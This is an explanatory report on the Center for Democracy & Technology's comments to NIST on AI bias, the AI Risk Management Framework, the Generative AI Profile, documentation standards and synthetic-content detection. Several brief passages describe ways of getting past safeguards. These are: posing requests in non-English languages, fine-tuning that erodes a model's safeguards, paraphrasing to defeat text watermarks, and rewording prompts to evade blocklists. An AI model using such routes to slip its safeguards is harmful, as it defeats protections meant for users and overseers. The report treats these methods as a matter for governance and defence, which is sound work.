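# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology and NIST's work on AI risk and safety

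## CDT, NIST and the making of the AI Risk Management Framework, 2019–2023

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and writes voluntary standards but has no power to regulate companies. CDT has sent NIST written advice on artificial intelligence since 2019, much of it about discrimination, such as housing adverts that never reach some groups, credit models that disadvantage one race, and police software trained on biased arrest records. Whether such harms count as "AI safety" issues became disputed after the government set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023–24. Many of the terms of that dispute come from earlier NIST documents, above all the AI Risk Management Framework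 (AI RMF) of January 2023.

### How NIST writes guidance

A NIST document often begins with a request for information, a public notice with a list of questions. Staff then write a draft, take written comments, hold workshops and publish a final text, sometimes after a second draft. For the AI RMF, NIST issued the request in July 2021 and promised an open, consensus-based process. A concept paper followed in December, drafts in March and August 2022, and version 1.0 in January 2023. Anyone may comment, and NIST posts the comments it receives. Unlike a regulator making a binding rule, NIST has no duty to answer each serious objection, so outsiders can seldom trace a sentence in a final text to the person who asked for it.

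NIST's guidance is voluntary, so nobody breaks the law by ignoring it. Following it gives no legal protection either. NIST states in a note to its 2022 report on bias that the report creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence. NIST guidance gains force when somebody else adopts it, for instance when an agency writes it into its purchasing rules, and CDT came to rely on such adoption.

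### The framework and its two entries

The AI RMF is a guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI. Elham Tabassi (2023), its listed author, describes it as voluntary, rights-preserving and tied to no particular sector or use. It has four functions. Under *govern*, an organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under *map*, it works out what a system is for, who will use it and who it could harm. Under *measure*, it tests the system for the risks it has mapped, and under *manage* it ranks those risks and acts on them, sometimes by withdrawing the system. NIST explains that govern covers the whole organisation, while map, measure and manage can apply to one system at a particular stage of its life.

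NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST took its fairly narrow definition of "safe" from an international standard. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Discrimination falls under "fair". The measure function likewise has separate items for safety risks and for fairness and bias. A hiring model that turned away qualified Black applicants would fail the fairness item but could still pass the safety item.

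NIST names discrimination among the harms to people that organisations should manage, but the framework lists fairness separately from safety. This matters because NIST asks for the most urgent priority and the most thorough process where a safety risk could cause serious injury or death, and it attaches no comparable instruction to bias. A body with "safety" in its name could also reasonably conclude from the list that fairness is outside its remit. Still, there is a case for the separate entry, because it asks organisations to test for bias in its own right, and that test might be lost under one broad heading of safety.

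### CDT's 2019 advice on standards

CDT's first filing in this series came before the framework. In February 2019 President Trump ordered a federal plan for AI standards, NIST asked the public for views, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2019) replied on 10 June. Some commenters had proposed proprietary standards with restricted access. CDT wanted any government-supported standard to be open to all so that outsiders could check who was complying. It also thought NIST was better placed than industry to run a process in which a wider range of interests had a say.

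CDT also asked for standard documentation. A "datasheet" accompanies a dataset and records its intended uses, upkeep and known biases; a "model card" does something similar for a trained model. CDT doubted in a footnote that model cards would suit neural networks, but developers now routinely publish them for large language models. NIST eventually drafted a standard for documenting datasets and models. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that CDT welcomed the draft and pressed for more guidance on documenting whole systems.

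The longest argument in the 2019 filing concerns audits. Some audits need only a system's inputs and outputs. CDT's example was a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face-recognition tool to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and got 28 false matches. This method misses other flaws, and researchers studying predictive policing had to examine the training data before they could conclude that software trained on racially biased arrest records would repeat the bias. CDT therefore wanted developers to plan for independent auditors from the start.

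It paid special attention to disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. A company that does not record race cannot test for this directly by comparing results across racial groups. Lenders sometimes infer race from other data, with uneven accuracy. CDT asked NIST to standardise the methods of inference, work out privacy protections for the sensitive data, and develop test datasets that different organisations could share. These were measurement problems, well within NIST's competence. NIST did not need to settle what fairness is to work on them because, as CDT pointed out, civil-rights law already prohibits discrimination in credit and housing.

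### The bias report, draft and final

In June 2021, NIST published a draft of its Special Publication 1270, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, by Schwartz, Down and colleagues. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) sent ten comments on the draft on 10 September. The final version, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), appeared the following March, and most of CDT's requests can be checked against it.

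CDT's first objection was to the draft's general treatment of bias across all industries. It said this approach works poorly where anti-discrimination law is at stake, as in financial services or criminal justice, and asked NIST to pair the document with guidance for particular settings and to give examples of uses that might break the law. Schwartz and colleagues added a section on the legal context and credited it to public comments. They explained disparate impact and pointed out that an algorithm can "screen out" an individual disabled applicant even when disabled people as a group score well, so comparing group averages would miss the violation. They still aimed for techniques that work in any industry, and presented the section as a reminder to developers, with a disclaimer that it was not legal guidance.

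CDT also wanted NIST to weigh the scale of a harm as well as its severity. It cited recommendation and content-moderation systems on social networks with up to billions of users, where the harm to each person may be slight and hard to see. In the final text, Schwartz and colleagues describe harms that spread into the wider society and mention hate-speech detectors that treat dialect as a sign of toxicity. Their leading examples are still hiring, health care and criminal justice, a list CDT had called incomplete.

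CDT asked NIST to recommend that every AI system, however low its apparent risk, give people a way to dispute a result and obtain a remedy, and that developers use the complaints to find systematic errors. In a passage on "recourse channels" in the final report, Schwartz and colleagues discuss appeals, human alternatives and the value of complaints to developers, but they do not recommend such channels for all systems.

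The two sides differed most over audits and transparency. CDT thought the draft relied too heavily on expert auditors, whom marginalised communities may have little reason to trust, and wanted public information about a system's design, workings and real-world consequences alongside any audit. Schwartz and colleagues left audits to later documents, saying that their quality and methods varied too much. They also gave a reason to doubt transparency as a remedy, citing a field test in which an advert for science and technology careers reached over 20% more men than women because women are a more expensive audience and the system was minimising cost. Anyone reading the code would have found instructions to minimise cost but no mention of sex. This is a good argument against relying on published code, but it hardly weakens CDT's request for information about consequences, since a count of the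 men and women who saw the advert would have exposed the problem.

The final version came closest to CDT's comments on monitoring. CDT had objected that the draft implied developers could deal with bias before release. In the final version, testing continues throughout a system's life, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that laboratory results may not hold in use. They also note, as CDT had in 2019, that monitoring for bias requires demographic data about users, which privacy law may restrict. NIST only partly met two smaller requests. CDT had asked for definitions of "risk", "harm" and "artificial intelligence system"; Schwartz and colleagues explain what they mean by AI, but their long glossary has no entry for risk or harm. CDT also wanted NIST to advise against deploying any system whose bias nobody can fix, but the final report favours outright rejection mainly for systems with no sound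 basis, such as those built on pseudoscience.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to CDT. Outside the legal section, the report credits little to commenters, and other groups had also submitted comments. In August 2021, the *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021) told NIST that technical safeguards could never fully remove the risk of bias, and called NIST's focus on fixing the algorithm "dangerously idealistic". NIST later described the main change between the versions as a new emphasis on the social setting of AI, which sounds more like a response to those groups than to CDT's numbered list.

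NIST listed "AI safety" among the key words of its report on bias, while CDT wrote of "non-discrimination and safety" as two separate considerations. Neither seems to have thought the distinction between bias and safety mattered much in 2021 and 2022.

### The framework drafts and the ACLU's objections

CDT's part in the framework itself is much harder to find. CDT is not among the 106 entries in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which lists responses to the 2021 request for information. It is also absent from NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, although the ACLU, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all commented on the second draft.

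CDT probably filed no comments of its own on either draft, but it may have taken part in ways these lists don't show. Three entries from 2021 and two on the first draft are anonymous. The Partnership on AI, a coalition to which CDT belonged in 2019, filed under its own name in 2021. NIST also held workshops, including one in March 2022 with a full day on harmful bias, and the lists of written comments don't record who attended. CDT's main recorded contribution at this stage was its advice on bias, which NIST treated as part of the same series of work.

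The ACLU (2022) made the fullest civil-rights argument about the framework in a comment filed on 29 September. Its main complaint was that NIST's second draft gave people affected by AI a "consultative" role. The ACLU wanted them among the decision-makers, with a say in which risks an organisation measures at all. It cited an algorithm that predicted patients' health-care spending, which hospitals took as a measure of medical need. Because Black patients had had less access to care and had spent less, they looked healthier than equally sick white patients. The ACLU argued that if users and patients had taken part in the design, they could have warned that hospitals would be tempted to use the tool this way.

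The ACLU also wanted more guidance on deciding not to build a system. It noted that NIST's diagram of the AI life cycle showed no point at which a project could be abandoned. It gave the hypothetical example of a fraud detector for public benefits that costs millions to build, millions more to audit and yet more in compensation for people wrongly refused. Dropping the system could be cheaper, even if the state then paid out more in benefits. The ACLU asked that organisations publish in advance the conditions under which they would abandon a project. It doubted that a voluntary framework could achieve this, since a company that has invested in a product has a strong incentive to sell it.

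Version 1.0 addressed some of these points. It contains items on decommissioning, on deciding whether development should proceed, and on letting affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. NIST changed very little about who decides. Affected people "inform" the framework's main audience, the organisations that build and run AI. NIST did not have the power to resolve the objection about incentives.

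### From voluntary text to federal policy

CDT wanted to address that last problem by making the standards binding on the government itself. In July 2023, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) wrote to the White House science office asking that forthcoming rules on federal agencies' use of AI directly incorporate the standards in the AI RMF and in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House statement of principles. Agencies would first have to consider whether AI was appropriate for the task. Vendors seeking federal business would also have to improve their practices, and CDT expected states and private companies to copy the result.

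CDT also wanted auditors to work from the framework's characteristics, including nondiscrimination, and asked that civil society help write the sector-by-sector "profiles" NIST was planning. Its reason was that, without agreed measures for the full range of harms, audits would concentrate on what is easy to measure, such as financial and physical harm, and neglect privacy, dignity and economic opportunity. This concern bears directly on the framework's separate entries for "safe" and "fair". A month earlier, in *CDT Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability*, CDT had told another Commerce Department agency that audit standards embody value judgments and need input from everyone affected.

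On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which greatly enlarged NIST's role. He gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. These included a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which became the Generative AI Profile, and guidance on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. NIST also had to develop ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The order also required the Commerce Department to produce a report on labelling and detecting synthetic content, which NIST wrote.

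Biden dealt with discrimination mostly in a separate section of the order on equity and civil rights, which gave assignments to the Justice Department, the housing and labour departments and others. His instructions for federal agencies' own use of AI covered both subjects. They called for minimum practices, drawn partly from the AI RMF, wherever AI affects people's "rights or safety", and NIST was to write supporting guidelines. The practices included checking for disparate impact, monitoring systems after deployment and offering human review of adverse decisions. This was close to what CDT had requested in July, but it bound only the agencies, and companies that sold nothing to the government could still treat the framework as optional.

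## CDT's advice on generative AI and the profile NIST published

NIST began work on its tasks under the executive order with a request for information on 21 December 2023, and CDT (2024) replied on 2 February. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or code. Most generative AI products run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other organisations adapt to many uses. CDT mainly argued that generative AI should be covered by general AI risk management rather than by a separate framework.

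CDT accepted that general-purpose models pose a distinct problem. A tool built only to scan CVs may carry a high risk of employment discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm. A foundation model considered apart from any specific use carries an unknown risk of both, because its developer cannot tell who will adapt it or how. CDT wanted NIST to supplement processes that cover every AI system with methods for these models. It feared that companies using a separate framework would manage risks piecemeal and overlook some.

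CDT also doubted that companies had much governance to build on. NIST had asked how developers should change their current practices to handle generative AI, and CDT objected to the question's assumption that those practices were adequate. It cited a 2023 KPMG survey in which only 19% of organisations felt they had enough internal expertise for robust AI risk management. In research from the MIT Sloan School of Management, most businesses were reluctant to agree that they had invested enough in responsible AI. In another study, even graduate students with a strong background in machine learning struggled to identify the harms that particular systems could cause.

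This is decent evidence of weak governance, although the two business surveys rely on self-assessment and KPMG sells advice on managing risk. It doesn't show that a focus on generative AI makes governance worse. For that, CDT relied on conversations with practitioners, which suggested that businesses might attend to language models and neglect everything underneath. Interest in chatbots could also improve governance by leading a company to hire its first risk team. CDT's practical advice applies in either case, because the company would need a list of its AI systems and people responsible for them.

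### Harms, mitigations and priorities

CDT asked NIST to develop taxonomies, or organised lists, of harms and to pair each harm with ways of measuring it and a "menu" of mitigations. An organisation could then apply standard safeguards to familiar harms and reserve its scarce expertise for new ones. Standards bodies could specify which safeguards a system must have before release. CDT suggested starting from existing lists, including the White House budget office's draft list of AI uses that affect safety or rights. It also wanted research into how companies adapt foundation models for hiring or health care, since the developer's safeguards may no longer work in the adapted model.

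Nobody can deal with every harm at once, but CDT warned that ranking harms mainly by the number of people affected would lead to persistent neglect of marginalised communities. Suppose one harm reaches 1% of a population of 1,000,000, and another reaches 40% of a group of 5,000. The first affects five times as many people (10,000 compared with 2,000), but the second affects its group at forty times the rate. A company that ranks by head count will put the small group second, and will do so again with the next harm that falls on the same people.

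The number of people affected still matters, as CDT argued in 2021 about slight harms on social networks. Together, its two comments imply that organisations should consider scale, rate and severity, but CDT offered no formula for combining them. It recommended consulting the affected communities.

### Valid and reliable measurement

CDT thought developers of foundation models were choosing tests because they could automate them and run them at scale. It wanted more attention to measurement validity (how well a test measures what it is meant to measure) and reliability (how stable its results are). A developer first has to define an abstract property such as fairness, then turn the definition into a formula, then check whether the formula still captures the property in the setting where people will use the system. CDT's example was counting how often two demographic groups receive positive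 outcomes, which captures only part of what people mean by fairness.

In this invented example, an employer uses an AI system to select applicants from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 30 | 60 |
| Selected, all of them qualified | 30 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 100% | 100% |
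| Share of qualified applicants selected | 100% | 50% |

A qualified applicant in Group B was half as likely to be selected as one in Group A. A developer who compared only selection rates would miss this difference and report equal treatment, as would one who also compared the share of selected people who were qualified. Selecting every qualified applicant would remove the difference, but it would produce selection rates of 30% for Group A and 60% for Group B, which might look like discrimination against Group A. The label "qualified" is also a measurement and may be biased.

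CDT therefore recommended measuring each property in several ways. It pointed to the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models as a possible template for assessing risk. Researchers had used this collection of benchmarks (standard tests) mainly to compare performance. CDT also wanted developers to document how they defined a property and the exact formula they used to measure it, and it wanted NIST to review these records when choosing measures for its guidance. To show how reliable a score is, CDT suggested reporting how much it varies when testers resample the test data, because a small improvement may be due to chance.

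CDT explicitly applied all this to AI safety. Companies would decide whether to launch advanced systems based on such tests, and CDT warned that badly designed tests could threaten people's "safety, access to opportunity, and well-being". Access to opportunity is a civil-rights concern, so CDT was already treating civil-rights harms as something a safety evaluation could miss.

CDT was less definite about how far to standardise tests. Shared tests make it possible to compare systems, but they may not reflect the people a particular system affects as well as a test designed for that system can. CDT asked NIST to encourage attention to both kinds of test, which left developers to choose between them. The problem is still open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices to support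 validity were "only beginning to emerge".

### Benchmarks in other languages

Most benchmarks for language models were in English when CDT wrote. Many developers assumed that a large enough model could apply what it learned in one language to others with much less training data, an idea known as cross-lingual transfer. CDT found some evidence for this between related languages but thought it too weak to support safety claims about languages in general. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in other languages with a machine translation of an English benchmark. Google had tested Gemini outside English only on mathematical word problems and summaries. A model could do well on such tests and still misinterpret native speakers' writing or lack information about where they live.

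The lack of benchmarks in other languages matters to English speakers too, because researchers had got round some English-language safeguards by putting the request in another language. A deployer might also believe a developer's claim that a model works equally well in every language, release a product in a language where it fails, and have no proper test to detect the failure. Without benchmarks, developers cannot tell whether they have improved a model in a neglected language. CDT connected these failures to unequal access to information and biased decisions, which makes the lack of benchmarks a problem of discrimination as well as security.

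CDT's evidence dates from 2023 and earlier. OpenAI has since published a version of the same benchmark in 14 languages, translated by professionals. This addresses the errors of machine translation, but the questions still come from an English-language test.

### Documentation, from model to product

A downstream deployer, such as a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's foundation model, has to rely on the developer for information about the model. In early 2024, developers provided this information in very different forms. xAI had summarised Grok-1 in a one-page table, Meta had published a fairly detailed model card for Llama 2, and OpenAI had written a long technical paper about GPT-4. CDT considered long papers informative but hard to compare, and asked NIST to promote a standard format. Despite its doubts in 2019, it proposed model cards as a baseline for foundation models.

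CDT argues for documentation because deployers change a model's behaviour after the developer has tested it, through the instructions they write or through fine-tuning, which is further training on their own data. The studies CDT cited disagreed about how fine-tuning affects bias. In some, fine-tuned models inherited the original model's biases or made them worse. In others, bias before and after fine-tuning was uncorrelated, or came almost entirely from the fine-tuning. The hiring company therefore can't determine whether its own product is fair from the developer's bias test results alone.

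Safeguards may not carry over either. Researchers had shown that fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples could make a model more willing to help with fraud or malware. Fine-tuning on apparently harmless data could also weaken its safeguards, so a deployer might damage them by accident.

CDT concluded that deployers need to know how the developer built and tested a model, and must not treat the developer's safety results as their own. It asked for records of the training data, including its geographic and linguistic spread, and of safeguards such as block lists, content filters and training on human feedback. It said developers should publish their tests and results for any downstream uses they had considered, and give deployers a way to report problems. CDT also wanted "system cards", which describe how a model works with its user interface, filters and other parts.

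CDT distinguished documentation from transparency. A plain-language account of where training data came from can help outsiders scrutinise how it was collected, but an engineer trying to preserve a model's safeguards needs different information. CDT also opposed fully automating documentation, because software can record a dataset's size or a test score but misses the human decisions behind them. People who record those decisions by hand may also notice risks while doing so.

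### The April draft and the July profile

NIST published a draft of the Generative AI Profile on 29 April 2024 and the final version on 26 July. NIST described the profile as a companion to the AI RMF and grouped its suggested actions under the framework's four functions. CDT had asked for this, but the executive order had already required a companion to the AI RMF when CDT wrote, so the match is not evidence that CDT influenced NIST.

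The draft was also fairly close to CDT's idea of a menu. It listed 12 risks and linked suggested actions to them. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, found the links inconsistent. For example, NIST linked a review of techniques for tracing the origin of content to "information integrity" but not to intellectual property. They also complained that several hundred actions counted as "foundational", too many to help set priorities. NIST cut the total number of suggested actions by about half, to just over 200.

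The draft treated "toxicity, bias, and homogenization" as one risk. Homogenization here means undesirable uniformity in a model's outputs. Murray and colleagues suggested limiting the category to inequality and discrimination. In the final version, NIST moved hateful content elsewhere and renamed the category "harmful bias and homogenization". The category's description includes systems that contribute to discrimination by performing worse for some groups or languages, which fits CDT's concerns.

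NIST also matched each risk in the final profile to the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI. It matched dangerous, violent and hateful content to "safe", but harmful bias to "fair" and to "valid and reliable". NIST counts discrimination among the 12 risks of generative AI but still classifies it outside safety, as it did in January 2023.

CDT's other requests had mixed results. NIST cautioned that a model's success in an examination designed for humans doesn't guarantee valid or reliable performance in that field. CDT had made this point about validity. NIST mentioned weaker performance in languages other than English as a form of bias, but a guidance document could not supply the missing benchmarks. The profile also didn't provide the standard documentation format that CDT wanted.

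CDT had at least two ways to influence the text. It had responded to NIST's December request, and NIST (2024) stated that the responses had informed the draft. CDT had also joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium in January, and Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, listed risk management for generative AI among the consortium's working groups. But many others used the same channels, and nothing in the final text can be traced to CDT alone.

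CDT probably did not comment on the draft profile itself, since NIST's list of comments on that draft does not include CDT. The list could be incomplete, but NIST asked for comments on a synthetic content report on the same day, and its list for that report includes CDT's known comment, dated 31 May. That is the only case that can be checked, and it makes an accidental omission from the other list less likely.

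Other groups also advised NIST at this stage. EPIC (2024) argued, much as CDT had in February, that NIST should treat generative AI risks as extensions of general AI risks, because impact assessments, data minimisation and red-teaming are useful across technologies. Murray and colleagues, who worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, wanted NIST to add risks such as loss of human control, deception and mass job losses. They also wanted companies to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and to adopt a policy for catastrophic risks.

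Murray and colleagues also addressed discrimination. One of the risks they wanted to add was "collective failure", which they illustrated with a foundation model that is biased against a particular group. If many employers use the model, the group is at a disadvantage with all of them. This is both a large-scale risk from advanced AI and a civil-rights harm. CDT and GovAI's researchers differed mainly over what organisations should attend to first, with CDT stressing ordinary governance and the researchers giving more weight to extreme outcomes.

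### The documentation standard

NIST took up documentation in March 2025 under its new "zero drafts" programme, in which it writes a preliminary standard with public input and then submits it to a private-sector standards body. CDT's staff had continued to work on the subject, and *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed frameworks and 21 empirical studies of their use. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), released that September, covered public documentation of datasets and models but excluded whole systems. NIST acknowledged substantial interest in system-level documentation but judged that researchers and companies had not yet developed it enough to standardise.

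According to CADE, CDT objected that many of the most significant risks arise from interactions between components, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already existed. It asked NIST to make clear that systems would be a focus of future work. NIST had already called systems "a natural future extension" in its outline, so the disagreement was partly about timing. NIST had a reason to wait, since a premature standard could lock in a poor format, but waiting disadvantages deployers and the public, who deal with complete products.

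The next version, NIST's July 2026 draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), still leaves systems to future work. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, the numbers it learns in training. This excludes a separate filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers, although CDT had asked in 2024 for documentation of such filters. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they found no principled basis for including some of these components and leaving out others, and they invite suggestions.

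The 2026 draft matches several of CDT's smaller requests more closely. CADE reports that CDT wanted to distinguish data for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, and to clarify whether "robustness" means resistance to attack or steady performance in changed conditions. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that developers state the stage at which they used each training dataset, list evaluation data separately, and cover both meanings of robustness in an optional field. They also recommend a field on governance, a topic CDT had found too thinly covered in the outline. CDT also wanted developers to disclose overlap between training and test data, which can inflate a model's scores, but the draft has no dedicated field for it.

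The draft also has no dedicated field for bias or discrimination. A developer could report error rates by race or sex in an optional field for "disaggregated" performance, or discuss discrimination in a general analysis of risks, but could also omit those error rates and still claim to conform to the draft. The software trade group BSA (2025), which had concerns about disclosure, asked for tiers of documentation and protection of proprietary information.

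NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and said the next revision may be final. It will then submit the text to INCITS/AI, the US committee that can propose it as an international standard through ISO and IEC, where NIST will be one participant among many. In its 2024 comments, CDT complained that membership fees kept public-interest groups out of such bodies and that a single ISO standard could cost over $200 to read.

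## CDT's comments on labelling and detecting synthetic content

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI or other software has generated or significantly altered. Fraudsters can use it to imitate a relative's voice, and propagandists can use it to invent an event. People also use image generators to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII). In April 2024, as the executive order required, NIST published a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024), which surveyed technical remedies and their weaknesses. In its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology called the survey thorough and asked for three additions: a process for coordination, access to data for independent researchers, and separate treatment of CSAM and NCII.

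### How the techniques work

Provenance is the origin and history of a piece of content. Metadata, the information that accompanies a file, can record it, for example by listing the tool that made an image and any later edits. The toolmaker can sign the metadata with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but not that the record was true. Many platforms strip metadata from uploads, often to protect privacy.

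A watermark puts the information into the content itself through small changes to pixels, sounds or word choices. In one method for text, a rule based on the preceding words sorts the possible next words into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model favours green words. A detector applies the same rule and counts the green words. Short texts are hard to judge because they can contain many green words by chance. If each word in a human text has an even chance of being green, a 20-word text would have 14 or more green words about 6% of the time, while a 200-word text would have 140 or more less than once in ten million. Paraphrasing also weakens the pattern. NIST's final version of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (November 2024) cites research in which repeated paraphrasing cut detection to 20% for texts of about 225 words. Anyone who has the code that runs a model can usually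 switch watermarking off.

Automated detectors look for unintended traces in a generator's output, such as unusual pixel patterns. They work without the cooperation of the generator's developer, but do much worse on generators they were not trained on. NIST cites a 2023 study in which image detectors were right 61% to 70% of the time on such generators. Generators have changed a great deal since then.

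A developer can filter abusive images out of the training data, block a user's prompt, or check a finished image before the user sees it, but filters miss things at each of these points. The developers of LAION-5B, a large public dataset of images and captions, tried to remove sexual material, but researchers still found CSAM in the dataset. Users can get around a list of forbidden words by adding characters or describing the same scene differently.

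A hash is a short code computed from a file. Once someone has identified an abusive image, platforms can compare uploads with a shared list of hashes without passing the image around. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar after compression or recolouring, but it sometimes matches unrelated images. Neither kind can find an abusive image that nobody has reported.

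### Coordination and access to data

CDT argued that no single company could make labelling and detection techniques work, and that errors could multiply as more platforms used them. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1,000,000 images a day, 50,000 of them synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the synthetic images (45,000) and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic ones (47,500), so more than half of its labels are wrong. Another platform with a different detector may label different images, leaving users to decide which platform to believe.

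CDT therefore asked NIST to explain how developers, social networks, search engines, app stores, researchers, civil society and users could work together, and to suggest where they might do so. It wanted labels that users can understand and tools that work across platforms. But it did not say who should convene these groups or how they should settle disagreements, so NIST had little to adopt beyond the general idea. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) made a narrower request, that NIST align its work with that of other federal agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which was writing a rule on impersonation. NIST could do that more easily, but this alignment would not bring in the companies that have to apply and read the labels.

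Some commenters had more basic doubts about provenance tracking. Garcia (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, warned that provenance records can expose sensitive information about users, and that making the records harder to remove can increase this risk. Garcia wanted AI companies to consider whether tracking was worth doing. CDT also raised privacy, but as something to protect while introducing the techniques. Research cited in NIST's final report gives Garcia's doubts some support. When people saw provenance information marked as incomplete or falsified, they trusted even honest media less than when they saw no provenance information. Unreliable labels may therefore be worse than no labels, which also supports the coordination CDT wanted.

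CDT's second request was for NIST to state that AI developers and platforms should provide data to independent researchers, with privacy safeguards, and help design studies. By CDT's count, NIST had called for more research at least eight times in the draft without saying who should do it or where the data would come from. CDT also pointed out that researchers' access was getting worse. Meta was closing CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study online harms, and more than 300 AI researchers had signed a letter alleging that companies had suspended the accounts of good-faith researchers and threatened them with legal action.

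Partnership on AI was more interested in how audiences understand labels, and suggested that NIST study such questions through its new ARIA programme, which tests AI's effects on people. NIST could run these tests without waiting for companies to open their records. But they would not show how people use commercial image generators in practice, and CDT complained that companies disclosed very little about this.

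### Why consent matters

CDT's third request relies on a difference between CSAM and NCII. CSAM is illegal whatever the circumstances, which CDT assumes but does not state. A developer with a trusted list of known CSAM can therefore remove every match from its training data without considering how each image was made or shared. Finding new CSAM is harder, partly because holding the examples needed to train a classifier (software that sorts images into categories) may be a crime. CDT said the law might need a safe harbour for this work.

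Known NCII is also fairly simple to handle. CDT considers it good practice for a developer to remove an image if they know that the person in it did not agree to its creation or distribution. Unreported images are harder, because two intimate photographs of adults may look much the same even if only one of the people shown agreed to publication. Consent can also be partial. In NIST's example, someone agrees to the creation of an AI image but not to its distribution.

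A classifier can recognise nudity, but it cannot determine consent from an image. To catch most unreported non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), it would have to remove sexual images in general from the training data, including medical and educational material, art, images that adults made consensually, and AI-generated images of people who do not exist. CDT expected this to suppress lawful expression and make the resulting model worse at legitimate tasks.

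NIST describes another reason to doubt that removing NCII from training data would achieve much. Models can combine things they have learned separately, so a model might produce a sexual image of a real adult who appears only fully clothed in its training data. Removing nearly all sexual images might prevent this, but it would have the drawback CDT describes.

The argument is less convincing for filters on a finished product. CDT thought a filter on outputs would probably also be unable to assess consent, but the company running the generator can check whether the user uploaded a photograph, named a real person or asked to remove someone's clothes. This evidence doesn't prove a lack of consent, but it helps distinguish an attempt to undress a classmate from a request for an anatomical drawing. A filter that used it would block much less lawful material than one that rejected all nudity.

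CDT suggested gentler measures: a service could show a warning when a prompt or image triggers a filter, or ask whether the person depicted has consented. CDT admitted that the question would be "imperfect and, likely, easily circumvented", since a user can lie. The question might still stop people who act on impulse, and CDT wanted research on whether it would.

CDT also asked NIST to examine two existing hash databases, StopNCII and Take It Down, and how greater transparency and wider participation could improve them. StopNCII relies mainly on victims to identify the images. This solves the problem of consent, because the person depicted knows whether they consented and the image alone doesn't show it, but victims have to discover and report the abuse.

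### Unequal errors

A detector can miss a fake or flag genuine work, and CDT expected both errors to fall more heavily on some groups. It said detectors would work equally well across skin tones and genders only if developers invested in representative data for training and testing. Most audio detectors were designed for and tested on English, so speakers of other languages might get less protection from fake recordings or have their own speech flagged as synthetic.

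CDT misread one piece of evidence in NIST's draft when it said that watermarking was particularly ineffective for academic writing and for languages other than English. NIST had said this about measures of perplexity (how unpredictable the words are) and burstiness (roughly, how much the writing varies). A watermark detector looks for a pattern that somebody added on purpose, whereas these measures apply to text that carries no deliberate mark, so they can misclassify a person's plain writing as a model's.

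CDT's concern was sound. In the final report, NIST added that text detectors flag English writing as AI-generated more often when the writer is not a native speaker, plausibly because people writing in a second language use more common, predictable words. The consequences can be serious, and NIST mentions students whom universities wrongly accused of cheating.

NIST also removed several passages on equity from the main text. In the draft, it wrote that synthetic content can disproportionately harm people who face discrimination based on gender, race or ethnicity. It warned that people with disabilities or limited language skills who write with AI might suffer discrimination if platforms labelled their work. It was also concerned that poor language coverage would widen disparities in the Global South, especially around elections.

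In both versions, NIST noted that mainstream tests of these techniques cover validity, reliability, safety and security but generally not fairness. A detector could therefore pass those tests and still wrongly flag one group's content more often than another's. This is a practical consequence of the AI RMF listing "safe" and "fair" separately.

### What changed between April and November

| CDT's request | NIST's final report | Result |
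|---|---|---|
| Set out a process for coordination | Says adoption depends on coordination, but proposes no forum | Partly met |
| Ask companies to give researchers data | Lists research topics but makes no such request | Not met |
| Treat CSAM and NCII separately | Keeps one joint chapter, with more warnings about their differences | Partly met |
| Avoid using classifiers to find unknown NCII in training data | Still suggests classifiers for sexually explicit material | Not met |
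| Consider legal protection for work on detecting CSAM | Describes legal obstacles and asks for research on them | Partly met |
| Explore warning messages | Adds them, but only for CSAM | Partly met |
| Explore asking users about consent | Does not discuss the idea | Not met |
| Examine existing hash databases | Names StopNCII as an example, without analysis | Partly met |
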